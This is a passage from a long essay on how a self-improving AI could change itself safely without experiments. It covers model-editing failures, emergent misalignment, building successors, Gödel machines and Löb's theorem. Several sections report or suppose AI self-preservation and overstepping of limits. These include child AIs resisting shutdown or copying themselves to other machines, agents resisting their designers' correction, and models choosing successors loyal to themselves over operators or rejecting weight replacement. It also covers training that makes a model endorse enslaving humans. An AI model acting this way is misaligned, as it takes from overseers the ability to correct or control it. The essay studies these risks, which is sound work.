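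A random change would almost never hit the critical weight. The researchers could find it by running one prompt through the model and looking for an exceptionally large internal signal, so a system could identify such weights and leave them alone. But the experiment makes it hard to believe that an edit is safe just because it is small.

Researchers have also studied useful edits, such as model editing, which changes some of a network's weights to replace a fact it has learned, like which city a landmark is in. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, alters one weight matrix in one layer. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues found that even one ROME edit could make a model collapse, so that its perplexity rose sharply and it failed at ordinary tasks. Well under 1 per cent of the edits they tried caused a collapse.

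In *The Fall of ROME* (2024), the same group traced the collapses to a flaw in the editing code. The code calculated the model's internal representation of the edit's subject in two slightly different ways and used both in the same formula. For a few subjects, the mismatch made a denominator almost zero, so the change to the weights became enormous. Using one representation throughout prevented these collapses. Researchers had been using ROME for about two years when the flaw was found. Each calculation was reasonable, and the fault was easy to miss because nearly all edits worked.

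Longer series of edits caused a different kind of damage. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Akshat Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made one edit after another to two older language models. The models slowly lost earlier edits and some of their other abilities, then quite suddenly lost most of what remained. A system that monitored only its average performance might have had little warning of the sudden loss.

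Newer methods, such as *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), do better. A layer with weights W turns an input k into the output Wk, and an edit that adds Δ to the weights changes that output to Wk + Δk. AlphaEdit allows only edits for which Δk is zero whenever k represents knowledge the model should keep, which leaves the layer's output for those inputs unchanged. In practice, the method estimates the protected inputs from a large sample, so the protection is approximate. In tests, Llama 3 kept nearly all of its general ability through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while older methods had ruined that ability by about 2,000. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025) reports reaching 10,000 edits, partly by limiting how much each edit enlarges the weights it changes.

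It is unclear how far these results carry over to ordinary use. Yang, Sun and colleagues argued in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) that the usual tests were too easy because they fed the model parts of the correct answer as it answered. On more realistic questions, editing methods' success rate fell from about 96 per cent to 38.5 per cent, and the methods they tried failed badly over a series of 1,000 edits.

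AlphaEdit's approach is probably more useful than its test scores to a system that cannot experiment, because the system could work out from the algebra alone that one layer's outputs for the protected inputs would not change. It would still have to know which inputs to protect, and a guarantee about old facts would not show whether the new fact is true.

In these studies, people chose the edits. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model does more of the work itself. The system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes its own training material about it and then trains on that material. It learned to write material that improved its answers to questions about the passage. But as it worked through several passages in a row, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Its performance didn't collapse completely, and its training had rewarded it only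 for what it gained from each change. A reward that also penalized forgetting might reduce the problem, but measuring what the system had forgotten would require tests.

A change to the weights can also affect how a model behaves towards people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

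The researchers picked those examples deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a system would do this to itself by accident. But it suggests one way a first-try change could alter a system's goals without touching any part labelled "goals". A system trying to improve its programming might train on a large collection of code without noticing that much of it was insecure. If its goals shifted as a result, it might have no reason to reverse the change.

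### The case for small changes

Despite these failures, in-place replacement has an advantage for a system that must rely on reasoning. If most of the system stays the same, it can concentrate on what changes. Yampolskiy suspects that slightly modified code would be easier to prove safe again than a completely new program. Turchin expects an AI to prefer gradual changes for a similar reason, unless some threat forces it to hurry.

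Bukatin (2024) conjectures in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* that a self-modifying system would more easily preserve its important properties if its changes were gradual and continuous. It could run a new part slowly at first and speed it up as confidence grew, or add the part to a few copies of itself and leave the others unchanged. In a neural network, it could start with the new part's outputs or weights scaled down.

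These methods would help mostly by letting a system see a problem early and react to it. Reacting is a form of revision, which the strict ban forbids. The system would still have less to reason about at each step, but only if small changes had small effects. The super weight and the editing failures show that this is not always true of neural networks, and changing one word in a program can reverse what it does. A system would need to know how sensitive it was to a change, as well as how much code or how many weights the change involved.

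Dividing a large change into small ones also makes the series of changes longer. If a system splits one rewrite into 100 steps, the total risk falls only if each step carries, on average, less than a hundredth of the rewrite's risk. This seems achievable for some changes, such as replacing 100 independent routines one at a time. It is less likely when the steps depend on one another, because each step then creates a temporary mixture of old and new parts that the system has to check separately.

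Some improvements may be impossible to reach by safe, small steps. Yampolskiy notes that if every small change to a system's present design makes it worse, and the better designs are very different, the system might have to become less intelligent for a while before it can improve. A person rewriting a program can tolerate a worse version for a while because her own judgement stays the same. But a system that rewrites itself in place has to make its later changes with intelligence that the earlier changes have reduced.

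## Building a successor beside the original

A system can keep its judgement intact throughout a redesign by building a successor instead of changing its own code. The original starts the successor on separate hardware and decides whether it is good enough. If it is, the original hands over control and stops running.

Building a successor beside the original avoids several dangers of in-place replacement. The parent's code stays the same, so no routine changes while a processor is halfway through it. The parent can also work through designs that would perform worse than its own, because a half-finished child doesn't control anything. If the child halts as soon as it starts, the parent is still running.

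Building a successor beside the original requires a second set of hardware, which may be expensive. It also results in two systems of similar power that may have different goals. Turchin calls this the parent-child problem and describes it as a fight for dominance between generations of AI.

### What the parent has to get right

A child AI may resist when its parent tries to switch it off. Turchin adds that the child might be right to resist if it is better than its parent. The parent may also fail to switch itself off when it should. A programming mistake may give the child the wrong goals, so the parent and each later generation must solve the same problem that human AI developers face.

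Turchin suggests two precautions. The parent could shut down an unsatisfactory child before the child is able to resist, or it could build a child that doesn't want to resist. The first requires the parent to predict when a system designed to be more capable than itself will become able to resist. The second requires it to set the child's goals reliably, and whether it can do that is in doubt. Taking both precautions would be safer than taking either alone, unless the same misunderstanding of the child made both fail.

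Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the general problem robust delegation in *Embedded Agency* (2019), their survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on. The initial agent decides exactly what its successor will be, but the successor is much more intelligent, so in a sense each has all the power. They compare this to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that will keep its purpose over time.

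They see two main difficulties. An agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down exactly, and a successor is useful only if it can act in ways that the agent did not work out beforehand. Someone visiting an unfamiliar city may plan a route in advance, but she doesn't plan every step, because she trusts her later self to manage the details. A parent would have to trust its child in the same way, although the child reasons better than it does and perhaps quite differently. (Proving that such trust is justified runs into a logical difficulty called the Löbian obstacle, which comes up later with proof.)

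The child has its own difficulty, because it must respect the goals of a less capable parent whose ideas about the world may be wrong. Suppose the parent's goal is to keep a river clean, and it has always measured cleanliness by the level of one chemical. The child discovers that this chemical is harmless and that another is killing the fish. It could keep reducing the first chemical or switch to the second. The parent's code doesn't specify which, because the parent never considered the question.

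Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor and keeping one's own goals stable, since an agent's future self is just another part of the world that its present decisions affect. That seems right about goals, but an agent that builds a successor has more opportunity for repair than one that modifies itself, because one of the two systems may be sound while they run side by side.

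### The halting-rebellion tradeoff

Turchin calls the choice between changing in place and building a second AI a "halting-rebellion tradeoff", because the first risks halting the AI and the second risks a conflict between the two AIs. If these were the only options, every self-improving AI would have to accept one of these risks.

The labels describe only the typical failure of each route. A system that changes itself in place can keep running with altered goals, and a child can halt instead of rebelling.

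Turchin expects an AI to use an option between the two, restarting from an edited copy of itself. Only one version runs at a time, so the two cannot fight. But if the copy fails to start, no AI is left to notice. A small separate program could wait for a signal from the new version and reload the old one if the signal didn't come, as many phones do when an update fails to start. Such a program is too simple to rebel, but it also can't recognise a change in the new version's goals.

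Running two systems need not lead to a conflict, either. To resist being shut down, a child needs both a reason to keep running and a way to prevent the shutdown. It has few ways to do that if it has no network connection and no control over its power supply, and it has fewer reasons to try if it shares its parent's goals.

Shared goals would not prevent every dispute, though. For example, a parent and child might both want to cure a disease, but the parent suspects that a bug has made the child's medical reasoning unreliable, while the child has checked itself and found nothing wrong. If the child is right, stopping it would delay the cure, so it has a reason to resist. It will believe it has the same reason if the bug also affects its ability to check itself, so the parent cannot settle the matter by asking it.

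The tradeoff is real, but the system has more than two options. It can choose a different route for each change, restart from an edited copy, or decline to change. Salib argues that many AIs would decline, because an improved successor could threaten them. But every way of making a large change carries some danger if the system cannot try the change first.

### Committing to the child

The ban on experiments prevents a parent from judging its child in the usual way, by running it and watching what it does. The parent can study the child's code, but it has to decide whether to hand over to the child before it has seen how the child behaves.

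Demski and Garrabrant discuss a problem with this kind of judgement. If a parent compares many draft successors and picks the one it rates highest, that rating will usually be too high, because a draft is more likely to win if the parent has overrated it. If the rating errors are as large as the real differences between the drafts, and both follow bell curves, the winner will on average be only half as far above the typical draft as its rating suggests. A fault can even help a draft win. For example, a draft that leaves out an important safety check may be rated highly for its speed by a parent that doesn't understand what the check was for.

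Under a strict ban on revision, keeping the parent intact during the build is much less useful. An intact parent is valuable mainly because it can see the child fail and take back control, and taking back control is revision. The parent can still finish the design with undamaged judgement and avoid changing code that is running, but keeping it running after that has no benefit.

The weaker version of the argument, which allows repair, is less of an obstacle to this route. A child that crashes in its first second does little harm, because the parent can correct it. But if the parent keeps the final say forever, the child is only an adviser. For the child to be a successor, the parent must at some point lose the ability to take over again, and it cannot correct any fault that appears after that. The parent may not get to choose when this happens. It might plan to supervise the child for a month,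 but the child could copy itself to other machines on the first day.

An error at this point can also do more damage than an error in one part. If a system installs a faulty file-sorting routine in itself, its evaluator and goals may be unaffected, although the editing failures in neural networks show that damage can spread. In a complete child, every part may be new. If the parent relied on one false assumption throughout the design, every part that might have detected the mistake could contain it too.

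But handovers happen less often than single changes, which can outweigh the extra danger of each one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 changes. If it makes them in place, each change has probability c of containing a fatal error and probability s of causing one during the switch to the new code. The expected number of fatal errors is 1,000(c + s). If the system instead puts 100 changes into each of ten children, and each handover has probability h of a fatal error, the expected number is 1,000c + 10h. The successor route is safer when h is less than 100s. If s is 1 in 100,000, h must be below 1 in 1,000.

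This comparison assumes that c is the same on both routes, but it may be higher for a child. A system that changes itself in place, and is allowed to learn from the changes, can see how the first change turned out before it designs the second. A parent designs all 100 changes before any of them runs, so it may repeat an early misunderstanding many times.

The transfer of control can fail even when the child is sound. Database engineers call one version of this problem "split brain". A standby server takes over because the main server seems to have failed, but the main server is still working, and the two accept conflicting instructions. Engineers usually prevent this by cutting off the old server's access before the new one starts to act. A parent and child could similarly both pay the same invoice, or each assume that the other had paid it. Cutting the parent off first would prevent the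 double payment, but the parent could then no longer step in once the child started to act.

The parent also keeps learning while it builds the child. If it copies its memory into the child on Monday and discovers on Tuesday that a supplier is dishonest, the child will start out trusting the supplier. The parent can send an update, but a child that stores knowledge in a different form may misread it. Building a successor therefore postpones the problem of converting old data but doesn't remove it.

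### Why a parent would want the child to share its goals

A parent that cares about results has a strong reason to want its child to share its goals, because a child with other goals would probably do less of what the parent wants. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this reasoning holds. The agent picks its own next policy at each step, as in the later work by Tětek and colleagues, but here it may pick a new utility function instead.

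What the agent chooses depends on how it scores the future. Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it gives each choice the score

Q = E[u + γV],

where E means the expected value, u is the immediate result according to the agent's present utility function, and γ is the discount factor. V is the value, *according to that same utility function*, of everything the agent will do later under its new policy. A future self that pursues something else therefore gets a low score, unless its behaviour happens to serve the present goal just as well. They proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches.

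In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. A realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because a future self that got maximum utility from any move would win fewer games.

Two other kinds of agent do not protect their goals. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it gets the best possible score, 1/(1 − γ), by using the bug. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present goals but assumes that it will keep following its present policy however it changes itself. It therefore gives the same score to leaving itself alone and to ruining itself, and may do either.

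Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not choose to change its utility function, but he assumed that the agent would modify itself only if it expected a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their realistic agent can choose freely between options with equal scores and still make only harmless changes. Their theorem is about an agent's own future policies, but the reasoning should carry over to a child, because a parent can judge a child by the same standard.

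An AI that wants a successor with the same goals may still fail to build one. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how each modification will affect its behaviour, and they list relaxing this assumption as an important next step. If the AI cannot experiment, the assumption fails in the cases that matter, as it would for Gandhi if he took the murder pill by mistake.

A parent may also knowingly risk a change in its goals. The agent in the theorem can adopt any policy, so it never has to weigh the child's abilities against that risk. Suppose instead that a parent can achieve 50 units of what it wants, and a child with the same goals could achieve 100. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the child will have goals worth nothing to the parent, the parent can still expect 90 units from the child, so it should hand over. If each generation faces the same choice, the original goals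 have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten handovers, even though every parent made the better choice by its own standards.

Copying the parent's goals exactly into a child could also be harmful. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant its goals to develop as it learned, the agent may prefer to stop learning. It may also stop exploring unfamiliar actions, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility. Such a parent might build a child that never discovers the mistakes it inherited.

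### How developers build new models now

Most AI improvement today resembles the successor route, with humans in charge of the handover. A developer trains a new model while the old one still serves users, then tests the new model, releases it and eventually retires the old one. The developer usually keeps the old weights, so it still has the old model if the new one fails. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

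AI systems do a growing share of the work of building new AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude rewrites the training code for a small AI model so that the code runs faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Humans were still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

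Anthropic released newer figures in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

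The company that sells the model reported these numbers, and there is little independent evidence to compare them with. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Anthropic ran an experiment on a problem much like the parent-child problem. It asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Progress meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work.

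This gives some reason to think a parent could learn to supervise a more capable child. But the agents succeeded by running one experiment after another. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Experimentation is built into how developers make these models. A training program runs the unfinished network on examples, measures its errors, adjusts the weights and repeats this an enormous number of times. A parent that could not run its child on tasks could not train it. It would have to write the child as ordinary code or calculate its weights by reasoning, and nobody knows how to do either for a system as capable as current models. The steady success of new models is therefore weak evidence about what a parent could do without experiments.

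### Models that shape other models

An AI may unintentionally pass on traits to its successor. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to prefer owls too. A misaligned model could pass on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations. The effect generally failed when the two models were built from different base models.

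This transfer would work for a parent that trains a child from its own base model on data the parent wrote. It might help preserve the parent's goals, but the child could also inherit the parent's faults, and someone reading the training data would see only numbers. Anthropic raises a related long-term worry that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

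One test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) asks a model to choose between two techniques for training its successor. One would make the successor adopt the goals that the developers specified, and the other would make it loyal to the present model's own values. The paper counts the first choice as aligned, even if the model's own preferences disappear as a result. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would give that answer only if following the developers was already its goal, or if it expected to be caught.

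In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) found that a model's choice can depend on what it has learned to mean by "I". They trained copies of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues each. Depending on the copy, the dialogues stated that the model was its weights, its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. None of the dialogues expressed a wish or a value judgement.

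In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor and is about to retire. Models without the extra training chose a successor that would follow the human operator 96 per cent of the time. Models that had learned to identify with their family, goal or preferences did so 41 to 46 per cent of the time. They made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of cases, and had it put their own instructions above the operator's in another 8 to 17 per cent.

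The study also bears on whether a parent would agree to be shut down. Models that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the untrained models to reject a plan to install new weights and delete the old ones. When the proposed replacement was an identical copy running elsewhere, models that identified with their goal accepted shutdown 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the untrained models and 11 per cent for those that identified with their running process. An identical copy is an easier case than an improved child, though, because the parent has no reason to doubt that the copy shares its goals.

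The models were answering hypothetical multiple-choice questions, with no tools and no real successor to configure, so the percentages may not predict what they would do. Still, plain statements about identity changed the answers strikingly, so a developer could probably accidentally make a model less willing to hand over to a successor.

### One change by both routes

Suppose a system wants to replace its planning module with one that looks further ahead, and the new planner has a fault. The system could swap the planner in place, or it could build a child that differs only in its planner and let the child take over some work while the parent watches. The table uses the weaker version of the argument, and its entries for the successor route apply only until the parent stops. After that, the child is in the same position as a system that changed its planner in place.

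| What can fail | Route | Who notices | What remains to repair it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The planner crashes when it starts | In place | The other parts, if they can run without a planner | Those parts, which have to manage the repair without planning |
| | Successor | The parent | The whole parent, including the old planner |
| The planner makes slightly worse plans | In place | Perhaps nobody for a long time | The system, which has to plan the repair with the faulty planner |
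| | Successor | The parent, if it compares the child's plans with its own | The whole parent |
| The planner gives one goal far too much weight | In place | Probably nobody, since the plans look right by the new weighting | The skill to make the repair, but no wish to make it |
| | Successor | The parent, if the difference shows before it stops | The parent, with the old goals, if the child does not resist |
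| Parent and child disagree about who should stop | In place | Cannot happen | Not needed |
| | Successor | Both | Whichever system wins, which may be the faulty one |

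## Proving a change correct before making it

If a system could prove that its new planner had no serious fault, it would depend much less on still being able to notice one. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs tried, and a system can write a proof without running the new code. The evaluator in the earlier example compared its two estimates the wrong way round, so an attempt to prove that it always chose the same draft as the old evaluator would have failed at that comparison.

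Proof is probably the best substitute for experiments that anyone has proposed. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a complete self-improving machine around it, though only on paper.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. One part does the program's ordinary work while another, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to both parts.

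The machine starts with a list of axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Some describe the hardware, for example that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere. Others describe the machine's surroundings, the resources each operation uses, and the initial contents of its memory, including its own code. The utility axioms define its goal, usually to maximize the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own source code, so a program can contain a full description of itself.

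The proof searcher then generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as copying in an axiom or applying a rule of logic to earlier lines. If those instructions work properly, no proof can contain an invalid step.

The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

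Here u is the expected utility, and t is a moment slightly in the future, because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time. If the machine finds such a proof before t, it hands control to the rewrite, which can replace all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

This rule is powerful because of its right-hand side, the value of not switching. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so that value includes any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the current code would earn 80 units over the machine's life, and a rewrite would earn 100. A simpler machine would switch at once. But if the searcher would find a rewrite worth 150 ten minutes later, and switching now would prevent that, the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching.

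Under Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, whenever the machine switches to a rewritten version of itself, the expected utility of switching is higher than that of waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. That expected utility includes the effects of any changes the new version will later make to itself, so a rewrite that would make the next one disastrous has a lower expected utility from the start.

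Schmidhuber points out that an optimal rewrite may make the machine less intelligent. If the highest reward comes from pressing one lever forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to press the lever faster. It could then no longer repair itself, but it would have made the right choice by its own utility function.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, an axiom stating that the memory never loses a bit may not contradict any of the others, but a machine that relied on it could prove that a harmful rewrite was beneficial. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic version should prove only that statements hold with some probability.

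The target theorem also concerns *expected* utility, so a rewrite with a 5 per cent chance of destroying the machine can pass if the gains in the other 95 per cent of cases are large enough. A designer who cared more about survival could penalise a breakdown heavily, but the machine might then be able to justify very few rewrites.

The Gödel machine also uses observation. It can read parts of its own memory and add what it finds to a proof, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. It may also prove that an experiment on its surroundings is worthwhile. A strict ban on experiments would leave it with less information to reason from.

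Schmidhuber has a good reason for wanting proofs even where tests are available. If a rewrite affects everything the machine does for the rest of its lifetime, fully testing it would take that whole time. The machine could test only one rewrite and would have no time left to use the result.

### Why nobody has built one

No one has fully implemented Schmidhuber's design, partly because proofs are so hard to find. Its proof searcher runs short proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time in proportion to its probability. If a language has 32 equally likely instructions, a given 20-instruction program has a probability of 1 in 32^20, or about 1 in 10^30. The searcher would need about 10^30 steps to give that program a single step. At a billion steps per second, this would take about 40 trillion years.

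Schmidhuber's guarantee leaves out this delay because the delay does not grow with the problem's difficulty. The machine could start with a better searcher, and current AI systems find proofs far more efficiently than a search through random programs. The time it takes to find proofs is therefore a weaker objection now than it was in 2003.

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, met other obstacles when he tried to build a Gödel machine, which he described in an interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He had built a system in which a running program could stop and inspect itself at about 50 million points per second on an ordinary desktop computer, but he was still working on an exact description of the system's operations that the program itself could use. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they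 are designed to reason about things that don't change during the proof, and a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes the theorem prover. Steunebrink also warned that an agent may have "no way back" after modifying its own software.

Today's self-improving systems instead learn from experience, such as the results of their actions or criticism of their answers, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 kept part of the Gödel machine's name but replaced the proofs with tests.

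### No test works for every program

Even a system with unlimited time could not judge every possible change correctly. Under Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give this example in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and a better program is one that outputs 1. A gate reads any proposed replacement and always either accepts or rejects it. Someone writes a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a program that is no better than the original or reject a real improvement.

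The same trick works against a gate that makes random choices, even if the gate only has to be right two times in three, and against a procedure that only has to pick out one improvement from an endless list of proposals. Moser and colleagues do not claim the underlying mathematics is new. They formalised their three main theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

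Rice's theorem is only a limited objection to relying on proof. A system that accepts only changes it has proved to be improvements will never accept a bad one if its axioms are true. The theorem implies that it must miss some good changes, but it doesn't need every good change to survive or improve.

The system can also write programs that are easy to check. For example, if every loop in a program has a fixed limit, such as 100 repetitions, the program must stop, and a simple checker can confirm that the limits are there. Linux uses this approach for small programs that users load into the core of the operating system. Its checker rejects any program that it cannot show to be safe, including some that are safe, and programmers learn to write code that it accepts. Schmidhuber similarly replies that Rice's theorem covers functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine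 will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how long the gate evaluates each program and how many proposals it considers. The gate can then simulate every proposal up to the time limit, which is a form of experiment. But the guarantee covers only the score within that limit. Suppose the gate scores the first 1,000 steps of each program, and every change gains one point in those steps but loses two afterwards. The gate would accept every change, and after 100 of them the score would have risen by 100 points while true performance had fallen by 100. A proof that covered only the first 1,000 steps would have the same weakness.

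### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Another difficulty is replacing the part of a system that does the proving. Suppose a system, the parent, acts only when it has a proof, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It designs a successor, the child, that uses the same axioms and the same rule but finds proofs faster. The parent cannot examine every proof the child will find, so it tries to prove that whenever T proves an action is safe, the action is safe.

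Although the parent relies on T, it can't prove in general that whatever T proves is true, provided its axioms are true. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. So if the parent could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it could also prove that every action is safe, including opening a valve that floods the building. It can't prove that falsehood from true axioms.

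The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "□L → φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ. If T proves L, then it also proves □L → φ. T can check its proof of L, so it proves □L as well, and therefore φ. By the assumption, φ is then true. T can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □L → φ. Since this is equivalent to L, T proves L, and φ follows.

According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

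In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in their paper on tiling agents. They called an agent "tiling" if it could approve a successor built on the same pattern, as identical tiles cover a floor. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argued that the problem affects the Gödel machine even if a rewrite changes its proof searcher only slightly. The new searcher would have to prove a rewrite useful before making it, but this is a good reason to trust its rewrites only if what it proves is true, and the machine cannot establish this in general. Schmidhuber had suggested that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher might be easy to prove useful. If Fallenstein and Soares are right, even this could be hard, because finding proofs sooner is useful only if it is good to act on them.

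*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) treats the difficulty as part of the wider problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, distinguishes an agent trusting its future self from the harder case of an agent building a successor more intelligent than itself.

### Ways around Löb's theorem

The parent can still check any particular proof that the child shows it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a solution in which the child may think but not act, and so serves as a theorem-proving assistant. For a self-modifying system, this could mean never changing some of its code. The system could then replace its proof searcher any number of times, because a fixed checker would examine every proof before the system acted on it. Checking a proof is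 usually much quicker than finding one, so the delay might be small.

Alternatively, the parent can use stronger axioms than the child. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁₀₀₀ can trust a child that uses T₉₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₉₈. After 1,000 handovers, the agent uses T itself, and the sequence has no weaker theory for its successor to use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's general result that each agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own.

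But the theories can keep getting weaker without becoming useless. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports two constructions with an endless series of agents, in which each agent can justify starting the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. This is possible for roughly the same reason that the numbers 1½, 1⅓, 1¼ and so on can keep falling without reaching 1.

Trusting a successor too much also causes problems. Yudkowsky described an agent that must press a button at some point but doesn't care when. It may leave the job to its successor if it can prove that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed. The successor reasons the same way, and so does every agent after it, so none of them ever presses the button.

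Some later proposals change what counts as trust. Ren and colleagues mention logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that a system has not yet proved or disproved. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that weighed informal arguments might be able to trust itself, but this is speculative because nobody has yet worked out how such a system would operate.

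This is all still theoretical, and nobody seems to have used it in a working AI that replaces its own prover. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent most changes, since a system can prove that a new file-sorting routine is correct without trusting any unseen proofs. The theorem matters when the system changes its acceptance check, and a few such changes could account for most of the total risk. The simplest answer seems to be to keep the checker fixed, but then the system can never improve the rules by which it judges proofs.

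### Software that people have proved correct

Real programs can be proved correct, and the proofs catch mistakes that other methods miss. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use memory and communicate. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods.

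Early use of the seL4 code had revealed 16 defects. The proof revealed another 144, or about one for every 60 lines. The programmers were experts who had planned from the start to verify their code, so even careful people can overlook many mistakes. The result also shows that sufficiently formal reasoning can find such mistakes without running the program.

Compilers are an even closer comparison to self-modification. CakeML is a compiler for a language in the ML family, with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2014, Ramana Kumar and colleagues reported using the compiler to compile itself inside a theorem prover, which produced a working compiler in machine code and a proof that it was correct.

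CakeML shows that a program can produce a new version of itself without a gap in the proof. But people wrote the proof, and the new version does the same job as the old one. For such a change, the old program supplies most of the specification, and the proof needs no assumptions about the outside world. There is no such specification for a change meant to make a system choose better goals for a research project or understand people better.

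Evidence also suggests that verified code is reliable in practice. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. These included CompCert, a largely verified compiler, but its errors were in the unverified parts. In about six years of computer time, the tests found no case in which the verified parts produced wrong code.

AI systems have begun to do this work. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, which gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. These were mostly small programs, much smaller than seL4. But models have improved greatly at formal mathematics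 in the year since, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

A low success rate would not be dangerous in itself, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the system can try again without installing anything. A bad specification is more dangerous, because the checker tests the program against whatever specification it receives and cannot tell if that specification is wrong. In *Verina*, a set of tests published in May 2025, the best model wrote a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose in only about half of the tasks.

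### What a proof leaves open

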